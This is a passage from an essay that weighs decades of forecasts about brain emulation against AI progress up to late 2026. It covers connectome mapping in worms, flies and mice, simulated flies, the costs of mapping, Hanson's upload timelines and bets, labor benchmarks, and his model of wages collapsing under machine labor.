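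| Hanson, 2016 | Human emulation | Within about a century | Date not yet reached |

Finney's warning fits this table rather well. The expected date was 41 years away in 1999, about 42 in 2008 and about 46 in 2014. The comparison is rough because the forecasts come from different people with different definitions of success, but the expected date moved back at least as fast as time passed.

### The roundworm and the fruit fly

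A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a brain or nervous system and the connections between them. The first complete one, published in 1986, was of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. To make it, biologists cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each nerve fibre from one picture to the next by eye. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete worm connectomes so far, covering both sexes and five stages of development.

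Researchers have used them to build simulated worms in which the nervous system moves a body and the movement feeds back into the nervous system. These reproduce a few basic behaviours. But nobody has a model that closely matches a real worm's nervous system in all respects, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list validated emulations of small animals as a goal.

That makes the worm the best test of Hanson's three needs. The scan is forty years old, and an ordinary laptop can run 302 simple model neurons, but the third need, the model, is still unmet. The wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly one neuron acts on another, or the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Recordings from living worms haven't filled the gap, since the best of them cover only about half the neurons at once.

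The fruit fly has nearly 500 times as many neurons. In 2024 a large collaboration called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Software traced most of the fibres and people corrected its mistakes. Other researchers trained software to examine electron-microscope images of a neuron's synapses and identify the chemical it releases. This method is quite close to Merkle's second suggestion from 1989, and it shows modellers whether each connection excites or inhibits.

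Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model the same year. They used one of the simplest descriptions of a neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Each neuron has a voltage V that drifts back to its resting level and moves up or down as signals arrive:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + input

Here τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, resets and sends a signal to every neuron downstream. All neurons follow the same rule and differ only in their wiring. If the modellers switch on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads through the network to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also recovered the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

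A second model, by Lappalainen and colleagues, covers 64 cell types in the part of the visual system that detects motion. The team fixed the connections from the connectome, trained the unknown parameters on a visual task, and found that the network predicted the activity of real neurons whose recordings were not used in training.

The two fly models are the best evidence so far for Hanson's claim that a crude model of small units can be good enough. The evidence is limited, though, because feeding and grooming are close to reflexes and the motion-detection circuit is among the best studied in any animal. A model can get these right and still fail at anything that depends on hunger, experience or mood.

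Berg and colleagues have since mapped a male fly's entire central nervous system, including both the brain and the nerve cord. The nerve cord is roughly an insect's equivalent of the spinal cord, so this map includes the circuits linking the brain to the legs, which the 2024 brain map lacks.

### The simulated fly of March 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae and eats. The Decoder reported the strongest version of the company's claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, whereas Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the work far more modestly, as an integration of models that others had already published.

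The brain is Shiu's model (he is now Eon's head of engineering), with input from the Lappalainen visual model. The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes information between the two. Events in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activate the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates which neurons fire next. The program then reads a few *descending neurons*, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster". The body's movement then changes what the fly senses.

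Much of what looks lifelike in the video comes from the last part of the loop, where controllers that learned to imitate real flies produce the walking. The brain model only steers these controllers. Real flies have more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon reads only a handful. Its staff chose by hand how strongly a given neuron affects, for example, turning speed. They describe the visual input as "decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

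Eon Systems also lists internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes as largely missing. Plasticity is the way connections between neurons strengthen or weaken with use, and without it the simulated fly can't form lasting memories. Strout warned in 1997 that uploads without an accurate model of long-term plasticity would be permanently amnesic, unable to acquire new memories or skills. Hanson's economics would fail without this ability, because his copied lawyers have to remember new clients, and he expected uploads to borrow money to train for trades they had never practised.

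Neuroscientists soon objected. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a virtual fly body walk by connecting it to a model of the worm's nervous system. They linked the two using deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thought a random network might do as well, and that nobody could tell whether Eon's fly was more accurate than a random network because the company had not published the details. Shiu largely agreed that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

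In Brunton's experiment, the training had to find a link between worm neurons and fly legs, whereas Eon picked neurons that earlier experiments had tied to turning, grooming or feeding. Even so, her result shows that realistic walking is almost no evidence that the brain model is accurate. A better test would be to scramble the virtual fly's wiring and see which behaviours survive. The feeding and grooming responses probably would not, and Shiu's model already had those before it was given a body. By the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, the virtual fly's brain has some features of an emulation, but the rest of the fly is a simulation.

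### From mouse to human

The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain. The MICrONS project, a collaboration of more than 150 scientists according to Lab Manager, found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in it. A whole fly brain has roughly as many neurons. People have so far proofread only a small fraction of the neurons in the mouse sample. The next projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the mouse brain.

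The largest human sample, from the temporal cortex, is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers have fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it.

The volume is a thousand times that of Merkle's first target, so in one sense microscopes and computers have far surpassed it. But he wanted fully automatic analysis, and in 2025 correcting errors by hand was still a bottleneck for mammalian tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost per checked neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

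Mapping the roughly 70 million neurons of a mouse brain at $100 each would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The price per neuron would have to fall to about one cent to map a human brain for Merkle's billion dollars. It halved roughly every five years from 1986 to 2025. At that pace it would take another seventy years to reach a cent, although a trend based on so few projects could easily change.

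It may be bending already. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* recounts an earlier estimate for a whole mouse brain:

| Item | Earlier estimate for one mouse |
|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million |
| Human proofreading | $7–21 billion |
| Microscopes | 20, running for about five years |
| Image data | About 500 petabytes |
| Total time | Up to 17 years |

Proofreading makes up more than 95% of the cost. The article's writer found brain emulation "absurd" on these numbers but became more hopeful after a year of research. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest AI tracing methods make at most a tenth as many errors of the most important kinds, which brings the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre down to about the cost of imaging it. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the cost would be around half a billion dollars.

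A human brain has roughly 2,500 times the volume of a mouse's, so even at this optimistic price it would cost more than a trillion dollars. Other methods might lower the cost further. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and it preserves labels on particular proteins. These labels provide some of the information about function that Merkle hoped to get from stains.

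On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a project that sounds like a possible shortcut to brain emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported that private donors are paying for about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, which the team will use to train an AI model. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. One scanner uses a very strong magnet to measure blood flow, and another measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce.

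This could be very useful to medicine, but it won't produce an upload. Strout estimated that magnetic resonance imaging resolves about a millimetre in an intact human brain, and that uploading needs a resolution of 1 to 10 nanometres, at least 100,000 times finer in each direction. Stanford's magnets resolve finer detail than those of 1997, but Zanichelli and colleagues still judge that such methods cannot resolve single neurons and so lack the detail an emulation requires. A model trained on the scans would resemble their diary example, but with much richer data.

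### Why the model lagged

Hanson was right that the computer would come first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is also Moravec's figure for a human brain and the speed of one RTX 5090. The simulation needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would take 30 to 60 of these cards. For mammal brains, memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations more than processing speed does. Research groups have used large clusters of graphics chips to simulate networks of simplified neurons approaching the size of a human brain, but they had to invent most of the wiring because no scan was available.

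Scanning came second. Cheap computing helped, since the AI software that traces neurons runs on the same kind of chip as other AI, but it helped much less with the physical work of slicing tissue and passing a beam over it. A mouse brain would take 100 microscope-years (twenty microscopes running for five years), and a human brain would take about 250,000 at the same speed. Merkle knew that imaging was a separate problem from analysis, but he hoped to use slices a micron thick. The teams that produced the connectomes have mostly cut slices tens of nanometres thick, so they need far more of them.

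The model is furthest behind, although recording technology has improved. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once, multiplied by the sampling rate, rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025. It doubled about every two and a half years, roughly as fast as graphics card performance per dollar, but recordings are still inadequate. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once while distinguishing each one. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and a million neurons in a mouse brain, around 1% of the total, and they usually sample too slowly to catch individual nerve pulses.

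A laboratory can spread the imaging of dead tissue over as many years and machines as its budget allows, but it has to record neural activity while the animal is alive, through tissue that scatters light and that electrodes damage. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. More recording of the same kind would not determine the connection strengths between neurons, because many different sets of strengths can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, experimenters have to switch particular neurons on or off and watch what changes.

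Researchers may be able to get round this by measuring everything in worms, flies and zebrafish. If they can do that, they might learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and proteins. They could then apply those rules to a scan of a human brain without having recorded each of its neurons. If this worked, it would provide the "good enough" model that Hanson assumed. But no one yet knows which details the rules must include. Glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and direct electrical links between neurons are all candidates. Some signalling chemicals also spread through the tissue and affect many cells at once, which does not fit well with Hanson's picture of small units that interact in a few limited ways.

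On this record, the 1994 condition has not been met for a person or any animal, and an upload before 2030, the Foresight Institute's bet, now looks close to impossible. The dates around 2040 and 2050 are still ahead, but they assumed something like a Manhattan Project, which hasn't happened. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, a tiny effort compared with the spending on AI chips. Some of the delay is therefore due to how few people have tried, and the slow progress is only modest evidence that the problem is intractable.

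## Whether uploads or AI would come first

No one has emulated the brain of any animal, so the order now depends mainly on how far AI has progressed. Hanson began his 1994 argument by guessing that the brain's complexity would make it slow to understand, and that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be just as hard, "one of the hardest design tasks we confront". Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so he expected them to reach the power of a human brain well before anyone knew how to program a computer to think like a person.

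Copying a brain was supposed to avoid the problem of designing a mind. Neuroscientists might learn how a synapse or a cell responds to its neighbours while still having little idea how the brain works as a whole, and that would be enough to run a copy on a computer. If nobody had built human-level AI by then, uploads would be valuable workers and investors would pay to make more of them.

So uploads would come first if people learned how small pieces of brain behave before they learned how to build a mind. The brain's complexity makes it harder to scan and model as well as harder to design, so that complexity doesn't show which would come first.

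Hanson hedged the argument in his footnotes. He wrote that the difficulty of AI was his impression from nine years in the field, and that many AI researchers disagreed. He also thought the hardware of 1994 might already be good enough for a slow AI that interacted little with the physical world, "say an A.I. contract lawyer". This possibility fits his claim that software would lag behind hardware. But if he was right, such an AI needed only software, which might have been developed at any time, while uploads still needed a computer, a scanner and a model.

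He accepted that computers would beat people at many specific tasks without human-level AI, and that people with computer aids would be many times more productive. So a program that wins at chess or translates a letter is not evidence against his scenario, which depends on human labour remaining valuable until uploads arrive.

### Learning from examples

Hanson contrasted emulation with rewriting in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a Scientific American interview he gave after his book came out. In rewriting, someone watches an old program, guesses how it works and writes new software that works the same way.

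The leading AI systems of 2026 came from a third method. Developers collect an enormous amount of human writing, and a training procedure adjusts billions of numbers in a network until the network predicts the next word well. This resembles rewriting because it starts from what the old program does, but as with emulation, engineers don't have to work out how the old program does it.

Hanson was right about the boldest part of his argument, that engineers could reproduce human abilities without understanding them. But he assumed they would have to scan a brain. A very large record of human writing, much of it already on the internet, was enough for a lot of useful work.

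Moravec came much closer in 1998, because he had noticed that faster computers changed how people wrote programs. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were handcrafted. At 100 MIPS, they had so many adjustable parameters that a learning program could set them better than a programmer could. Programs that read printed text had changed similarly. At the end of the 1980s they relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, but once computers passed 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognised several thousand spoken words. It had learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers.

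He had a biological reason to expect more of this. The human genome contains only a few billion bits, but a brain has 100 billion neurons, so the genome can't specify every link and many must be learned. Similarly, programmers had written robot programs line by line when they took up a few hundred thousand bytes, but by the time the programs reached tens of millions of bytes, most of their content was learned.

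He therefore expected manufacturers to train programs on supercomputers at the factory. Each customer's copy of a speech program was "born" fully educated, whereas an animal has to learn everything for itself. Hanson had called copying the source of the most dramatic consequences of uploads, and in Moravec's account any trained program can be copied just as easily. Moravec was thinking mainly of robots, but the method has so far worked better for text and code than for housework.

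Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, proposed borrowing the brain's learning rules without copying any particular brain. He had little faith in systems like CYC, an encyclopedia of facts that a team had spent over a decade entering by hand. He preferred networks that would learn from experience, as a child does, using cameras, microphones and conversation. As evidence that the cortex is a general-purpose learner, he cited an experiment in which researchers rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, which then became sensitive to visual features. If most of the cortex's structure comes from experience, engineers need only a few learning rules and a rough initial layout.

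Bostrom misjudged which learning rule would work. Backpropagation, the standard training method, calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. He thought it was fine for up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", and he couldn't see where such detailed error signals would come from outside a few specialised tasks. Developers now use backpropagation to train the world's largest models. Next-word prediction supplies the error signals, because the text always contains the correct next word.

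The underlying disagreement is about where a mind's complexity comes from. If a mind needs thousands of intricate, separately designed parts, then writing one could take centuries and copying a brain looks attractive. If a fairly simple learner can learn most of what it needs from examples, people only have to design the learner. Progress since 2012 strongly favours the second view. Hanson could fairly reply that the examples came from people, so these systems depend heavily on the brains he wanted to copy.

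### The defence in *The Age of Em*

In his 2016 book, Hanson still expected uploads to come first. He counted both hand-written code and learning from data as ordinary AI. He thought ordinary AI would need another two to four centuries, at past rates of progress, to reach human level in a typical subfield.

He got this figure by asking AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. They generally answered less than 10%, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 years, and at 5% it would take 400. The method is attractive because it asks researchers about progress they have already seen. It also gives much later dates than asking researchers directly when human-level AI will arrive. Surveys that did so got answers of 30 or 40 years, as Grace (2015) pointed out in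 *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*

A larger survey in 2016 made the method look much less reliable, because the forecast shifted by about a century depending on whose answers were used. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied Hanson's calculation to all the responses and got 2056, but got 2162 for respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield. Perhaps the more experienced respondents were remembering decades of slow progress.

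The calculation also assumes steady progress, but 67% of the 2016 respondents said that progress was accelerating. Two AI Impacts summaries give different figures for Hanson's own sample. One reports that a single respondent saw acceleration, and the other reports 44%. Acceleration would greatly shorten the time remaining. If a field has covered 5% of the distance and its total progress doubles every two years, it will cover the rest in about nine years.

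Some critics accepted that uploads would come first but thought ordinary AI would follow within hours, because millions of very fast copied researchers would develop it. Hanson answered by counting how many times the economy would double before ordinary AI arrived. If ordinary AI is 300 years away and the economy doubles every 15 years, it will double 20 times first. If uploads appear halfway, ten doublings remain. Even if the economy then doubled every month, uploads that ran fast enough to experience a century per doubling would live through a thousand years before ordinary AI arrived. He doubted that extra researchers would shorten that period much, since in his view most useful innovation happens outside formal research.

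*Book Review*, a review on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes Hanson as at first expecting his book's analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10% unconditionally. (When Hanson later quoted the passage himself, the second figure was 5%.) He then raised the unconditional figure to 80%, because he had come to think that ordinary software would take over mental work gradually, one task at a time, and would leave plenty for uploads to do whenever they arrived.

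The 80% applies to a weaker claim than the one he made in 1994. The newer claim doesn't require uploads to come before AI, as long as they are good enough to earn a sizable share of world income when they arrive. He thought the book would still be a useful guide if that share was only 10%. This claim is much harder to refute, because almost no progress in AI would contradict it short of a system that does everything better than uploads.

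In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) sorted his conclusions by how much they depended on uploads. Some, including falling wages and much faster growth, needed only "robots", which he defined as factory-made machines that replace people in most work tasks and run on software that can be copied. Others needed emulations, which would remember being human, fall in love and gossip. He expected most of a population of trillions to be copies of a few hundred people. By this account, if AI comes first, his economic forecasts could still apply, but his forecasts about the society of emulations would not.

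### Hanson's view since language models

In 2019 Hanson still saw the AI boom as no different from earlier ones, according to notes by AI Impacts. He returned to the question in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news. He gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI, said he was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He thought emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first.

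His reasons were partly personal. In 1983, impressive demonstrations persuaded him that AI was close, so he left graduate school in physics and went to Silicon Valley to work on it. He later concluded that equally impressive demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how far off AI is. But they can also overestimate the distance. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he tried new ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

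Hanson proposed watching pay instead. Far more of the world's income goes to human workers than to machines, far more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI. He would start to worry when AI's share got high. That share is still small. Companies spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, equivalent to about 0.2% of world product, while people earn more than half. But because this measure tracks spending, it can miss a large rise in the amount of work AI does if the price falls steeply. If AI does a $50 job for five cents, AI's income rises by only five cents.

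He put money on a similar idea in Hanson (2014), *AI Boom Bet Offers*. If software was about to take over many more jobs, he reasoned, demand for computer hardware would soar. He therefore offered several bets on US statistics for 2025:

| Hanson bet against | Earlier level | Odds he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics above 5% of the economy | 1.56% in 2012 | 20 to 1 |
| Labour share of income below 40% | 58%, down from 64% a decade earlier | 12 to 1 |
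| Computing and engineering above 15% of degrees | 7.9% in 2010 | 8 to 1 |
| More than 200,000 computer science graduates | 43,000 in 2010 | 10 to 1 |

One reader took the first bet for $50. Chris Hallquist took the second, staking $100 against Hanson's $1,200. On 1 January 2025 Hanson added that he had won but that Hallquist was "nowhere to be found".

He deserves credit for betting, and people who expected mass automation within ten years of 2014 were wrong. But the thresholds were so far from existing levels that AI could improve greatly without crossing them. The bets also closed just before AI agents became useful, and none of them concerned uploads.

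There is little evidence that Hanson has changed his mind since. Notes for a podcast interview by Cognitive Revolution include the heading "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years", which would be sooner than 2150, but a heading alone is weak evidence. He still speaks about the upload scenario, and gave a talk called *The Age of EM* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico (Hanson, 2026).

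### AI at work in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index is probably the best single test of whether uploads or AI would come first, because it uses real paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that people had already completed for money. The score is the percentage of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the human's (Manifold, *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?*).

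In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5% on the index. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times as high, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Still, a 59% rejection rate would soon put a freelancer out of business, and the index covers only work that can be delivered over the internet.

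METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. That length doubled roughly every seven months from 2019. It reached about 14.5 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have since exceeded that. The measure shows how quickly agents have improved at long tasks, but an employer would usually want them to succeed more than half the time.

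Some of the strongest evidence comes from people judging their own professions. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) wrote that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it with a staff of about 35. Many of his friends and former colleagues disagreed. He also distinguished reproducing the council's old work from deciding what it should do next.

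In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that he never again expects to prove a theorem because anyone needs him to. Aaronson still unloads the dishwasher. In 1994 Hanson expected early uploads to lack good bodies, so janitors' jobs should be safe for longer than programmers'. He was right about which work is easier for a mind in a computer, although that mind was an AI rather than an upload.

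Is this human-level AI? The answer depends on which definition one uses:

- Hanson's 1994 standard was economic. Having loyal human-level AIs would be like owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself, so there would be hardly any point in working except for pleasure.
- *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It gives a 25% chance of this by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.
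- A survey of thousands of AI researchers, described in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, asked when AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people.

These events could be decades apart. An AI that did 90% of office jobs would meet the second standard while plumbers and nurses carried on as before. The definitions also don't settle some cases, such as a system that does every task in a job but needs a person to assign the tasks and check the results. *My AI Opinions* argues that AI is in a sense already smart enough for most knowledge work, but is held back by confusion, lack of initiative, poor awareness of its situation and a tendency to make things up. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, doubts that any single milestone a laboratory could reach would suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, people may never agree on when AI reached human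 level.

AI has not clearly met any of these standards, so uploads could still come first, but that seems very unlikely. AI can already do a good share of paid remote projects to a client's satisfaction, while nobody can emulate a worm. The 1994 wage forecast stays at *condition not met*, but Hanson's separate judgement that the upload scenario was "rather likely" now looks like a mistake.

### Rival timetables

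Most of Hanson's contemporaries expected AI much sooner than he did. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil expected machines to have the range of human intelligence by about 2029.

In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky estimated that computers equivalent to a human would arrive around 2035, and called that estimate pessimistic. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) quoted Yudkowsky's argument that computing power would become infinite four years after human-level computers took over the research. They would take two years to double computer speeds. Running twice as fast, they would double speeds again in one year, then in six months, and so on. The times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, add up to four years.

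Hanson objected that extra minds had not sped up hardware this way before. The human population grew for a long time with no improvement in computers, and he doubted that putting crowds of people to work on computing in 1700 would have helped much. He also didn't expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers the following year would double the rate of progress. These are good objections to the four-year calculation, but they don't affect the 2035 date, which came from extrapolating the ordinary trend in computer speeds.

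Bostrom gave separate dates for hardware and software. He put the brain's computing power between 10¹⁴ operations a second, Moravec's figure, and 10¹⁷, which assumes simulating every neuron. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts came true. In a 2005 postscript he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018.

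For software, he made what he called a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012, but they did not. AlexNet appeared that year, and its developers had trained it by the method he had dismissed.

| Forecast | What it dates | Date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Date not yet reached |
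| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Human-equivalent computers | About 2035 | Date not yet reached |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputers with the power of a brain | 2004 to 2024, depending on the estimate | Borne out |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Enough neuroscience to copy the brain's principles | About 2012 | Refuted |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Date not yet reached |
| Moravec, 1998 | Machines overtake the last human skills | By about 2050 | Date not yet reached |
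| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | About 2029 | Date not yet reached |
| Hanson, early 2020s | Human-level AI | Median 2150, and not within thirty years | Date not yet reached |

Bostrom had set out "the case for" superintelligence in the first third of the century, or by 2033. But in 2008 he explained that one could also make a case against it, and that he gave superintelligence by that date less than a 50% chance.

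The forecasts by Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil all end between 2029 and 2035. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because all four relied heavily on faster computers and Bostrom took his lower estimate of the brain's computing power from Moravec. Even so, their dates now look much better than Hanson's 2150, because AI in 2026 is about as advanced as one would expect if they were roughly right.

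### How accurate such forecasts have been

In a passage of *The Age of Em* that the *Book Review* reproduces, Hanson defended long-range forecasting with a 2013 study by Charbonneau and colleagues. They compared the predicted and actual dates of milestones in a thousand published technology forecasts. The forecasts were significantly better than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead, and on average the milestones came a few years earlier than forecast. Hanson also cited an assessment that a 1967 book of forecasts for the year 2000 was 80% correct on computers and communications and 50% correct on other technology.

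The reviewer thought this overstated the case, because most of these forecasts were simple estimates rather than descriptions of a whole society. Hanson's one older example was a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins. The reviewer found eight of its 28 predictions at least somewhat correct. The wrong ones included strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q.

The 2016 survey of AI researchers allows a more direct test. For each of 32 specific milestones, a random group of at least 24 respondents estimated when AI would pass it. On average, they expected AI to pass 20 of the 32 within ten years. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared the forecasts with events. The researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six, so they showed no general bias towards optimism or pessimism. Only one result fell outside their 90%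 range. They had been almost sure that AI would beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* by the time of the comparison, but it had not.

That is a very good record, and better than the field's reputation. But the researchers were forecasting only a few years ahead, for methods they already used and tasks narrow enough that everyone could agree when a machine had succeeded. The 1990s writers had to look thirty years ahead and guess which methods people would use. Neither study measures the kind of error Hanson made, which was to leave out the route that AI developers eventually took.

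## The theory of rising and then collapsing wages

Hanson argued that wages would collapse, first in words in 1994 and then in equations in 1998. The 1994 argument is about people who copy themselves. The 1998 argument assumes only machines that can do a worker's job and that factories can make as fast as employers want them, so it applies to AI as well as to uploads.

### The lawyer and her copies

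Hanson began the 1994 argument with an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The lawyer would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would start with nothing. Hanson thought the lawyer might well agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether the copy could earn enough as a lawyer to cover a minimum standard of living.

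The copy doesn't need a benefactor either, because if lawyers earn well above that minimum, she can borrow the price of her own brain and body, repay it from her wages and still be glad to exist. Suppose she needs $10,000 a year to live on and $20,000 a year to repay the loan. Copying then makes sense at any wage above $30,000, and each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage closer to that figure. When computers get cheaper, the loan shrinks and wages can fall further.

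Hanson argued that wages would fall even if most uploads refused to be copied. His argument needed only a few willing uploads, enough that they couldn't conspire to keep their wages up. The number of lawyers, for example, would grow, but many of the original lawyers would lose their work, and a large fraction of all lawyers would be copies of one woman. He expected the lowest wage that uploads would accept to keep falling, because lenders would look for capable people who demanded the least and so were the likeliest to repay. Each round of copying would therefore favour uploads who valued life even when it was hard. Wages would stop falling, at the latest, when a poorer life would make uploads too unproductive to pay for it.

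He listed several things that would slow this down. Early uploads would lack good bodies. A large family of copies would think alike, which is a drawback in creative trades. People learn most of a job from their co-workers, who at first would mostly be humans working at ordinary speed. If no upload knew a trade, copies entering it would have to borrow to pay for training as well as hardware.

These obstacles only delay the fall in wages, but a law could prevent it. For example, a bar association that refused to license copies would protect lawyers' pay. When Joe Jenkins, a reader on the Extropians list, suggested in October 1998 that politics might stop the whole process, Hanson answered that the first step was to work out what would happen without intervention. That order seems sensible, but it means the forecast only covers what markets would do without intervention.

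### A growth model with machine workers

The worry that machines could replace workers goes back at least to the economist David Ricardo in 1821. Since then machines had mostly raised the demand for skilled labour, and most economists expected that to continue. Hanson wanted one model that allowed for both the rising wages of the past and a later collapse. The equations below come from the revised version of the paper he first posted on 30 September 1998.

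Hanson started from a standard formula for how much an economy produces:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour and M is ordinary computers. K is every other kind of capital, from factories and roads to education. The exponents show how much each input matters, so that 1% more labour raises output by α%. Hanson then split labour in two:

L = H + U

H stands for human workers and U for machines intelligent enough to replace them. In the first formula, ordinary computers multiply the value of labour, so they complement workers. In the second, machine workers are added to human workers, so they are substitutes.

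Competition sets the wage equal to labour's marginal product, which in this formula is αY/L. As long as nobody builds machine workers, L is the number of human workers, so the wage is a fixed fraction of output per worker and rises in proportion to it.

Investors decide when this ends. Someone who buys a computer at price P gives up the interest I on the money, and also loses value as computers get cheaper. To break even, the computer must earn each year

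(I + c)P

where c is the rate at which computer prices fall. If prices halve every two years, c is about 35% a year, compounded continuously. At 5% interest, a $1,000 computer then has to earn about $400 a year.

Under this formula, investors build no machine workers (U = 0) as long as one would cost more than it could earn back at human wages. Once computers are cheap enough, investors keep building them as long as the wage is above (I + c)P. Each machine worker adds to L and lowers the wage, until the wage equals (I + c)P. From then on, this arbitrage sets the wage for both humans and machines. If interest rates hold steady, wages halve whenever computer prices halve.

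In Hanson's 1994 account, wages could not fall below what some upload would accept. In his 1998 model, the only floor is the cost of the machines' hardware, and Hanson noted that wages could therefore fall below what a human needs to survive. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) also links wages to the cost of machines. In its model, the wages of workers whom AI can replace follow the price of AI during the transition, and afterwards those workers all have jobs building AI.

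### The worked example

To find the growth rate, Hanson combined these conditions into one equation. With g_A for the growth of general technology and g_H for the growth of the human population, output grows at

g = (g_A + α̃ g_H + γ̃ c) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Here α̃ is the exponent on work that only humans do, and γ̃ is the exponent on everything computers do. Before machine intelligence becomes cost-effective, α̃ equals α and γ̃ equals γ. Afterwards α̃ is zero and γ̃ is α + γ, because computers can then supply labour too.

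Hanson chose α = .25, β = .5 and γ = .02, with population growing 1.5% a year, technology improving 1% a year and computer prices halving every two years. The last column below shows a variation in which people keep a share of .05 for jobs that only humans can fill.

| | Before machine intelligence | After | After, with a human-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| α̃ | .25 | 0 | .05 |
| γ̃ | .02 | .27 | .22 |
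| Top of the fraction | .0207 | .1036 | .0870 |
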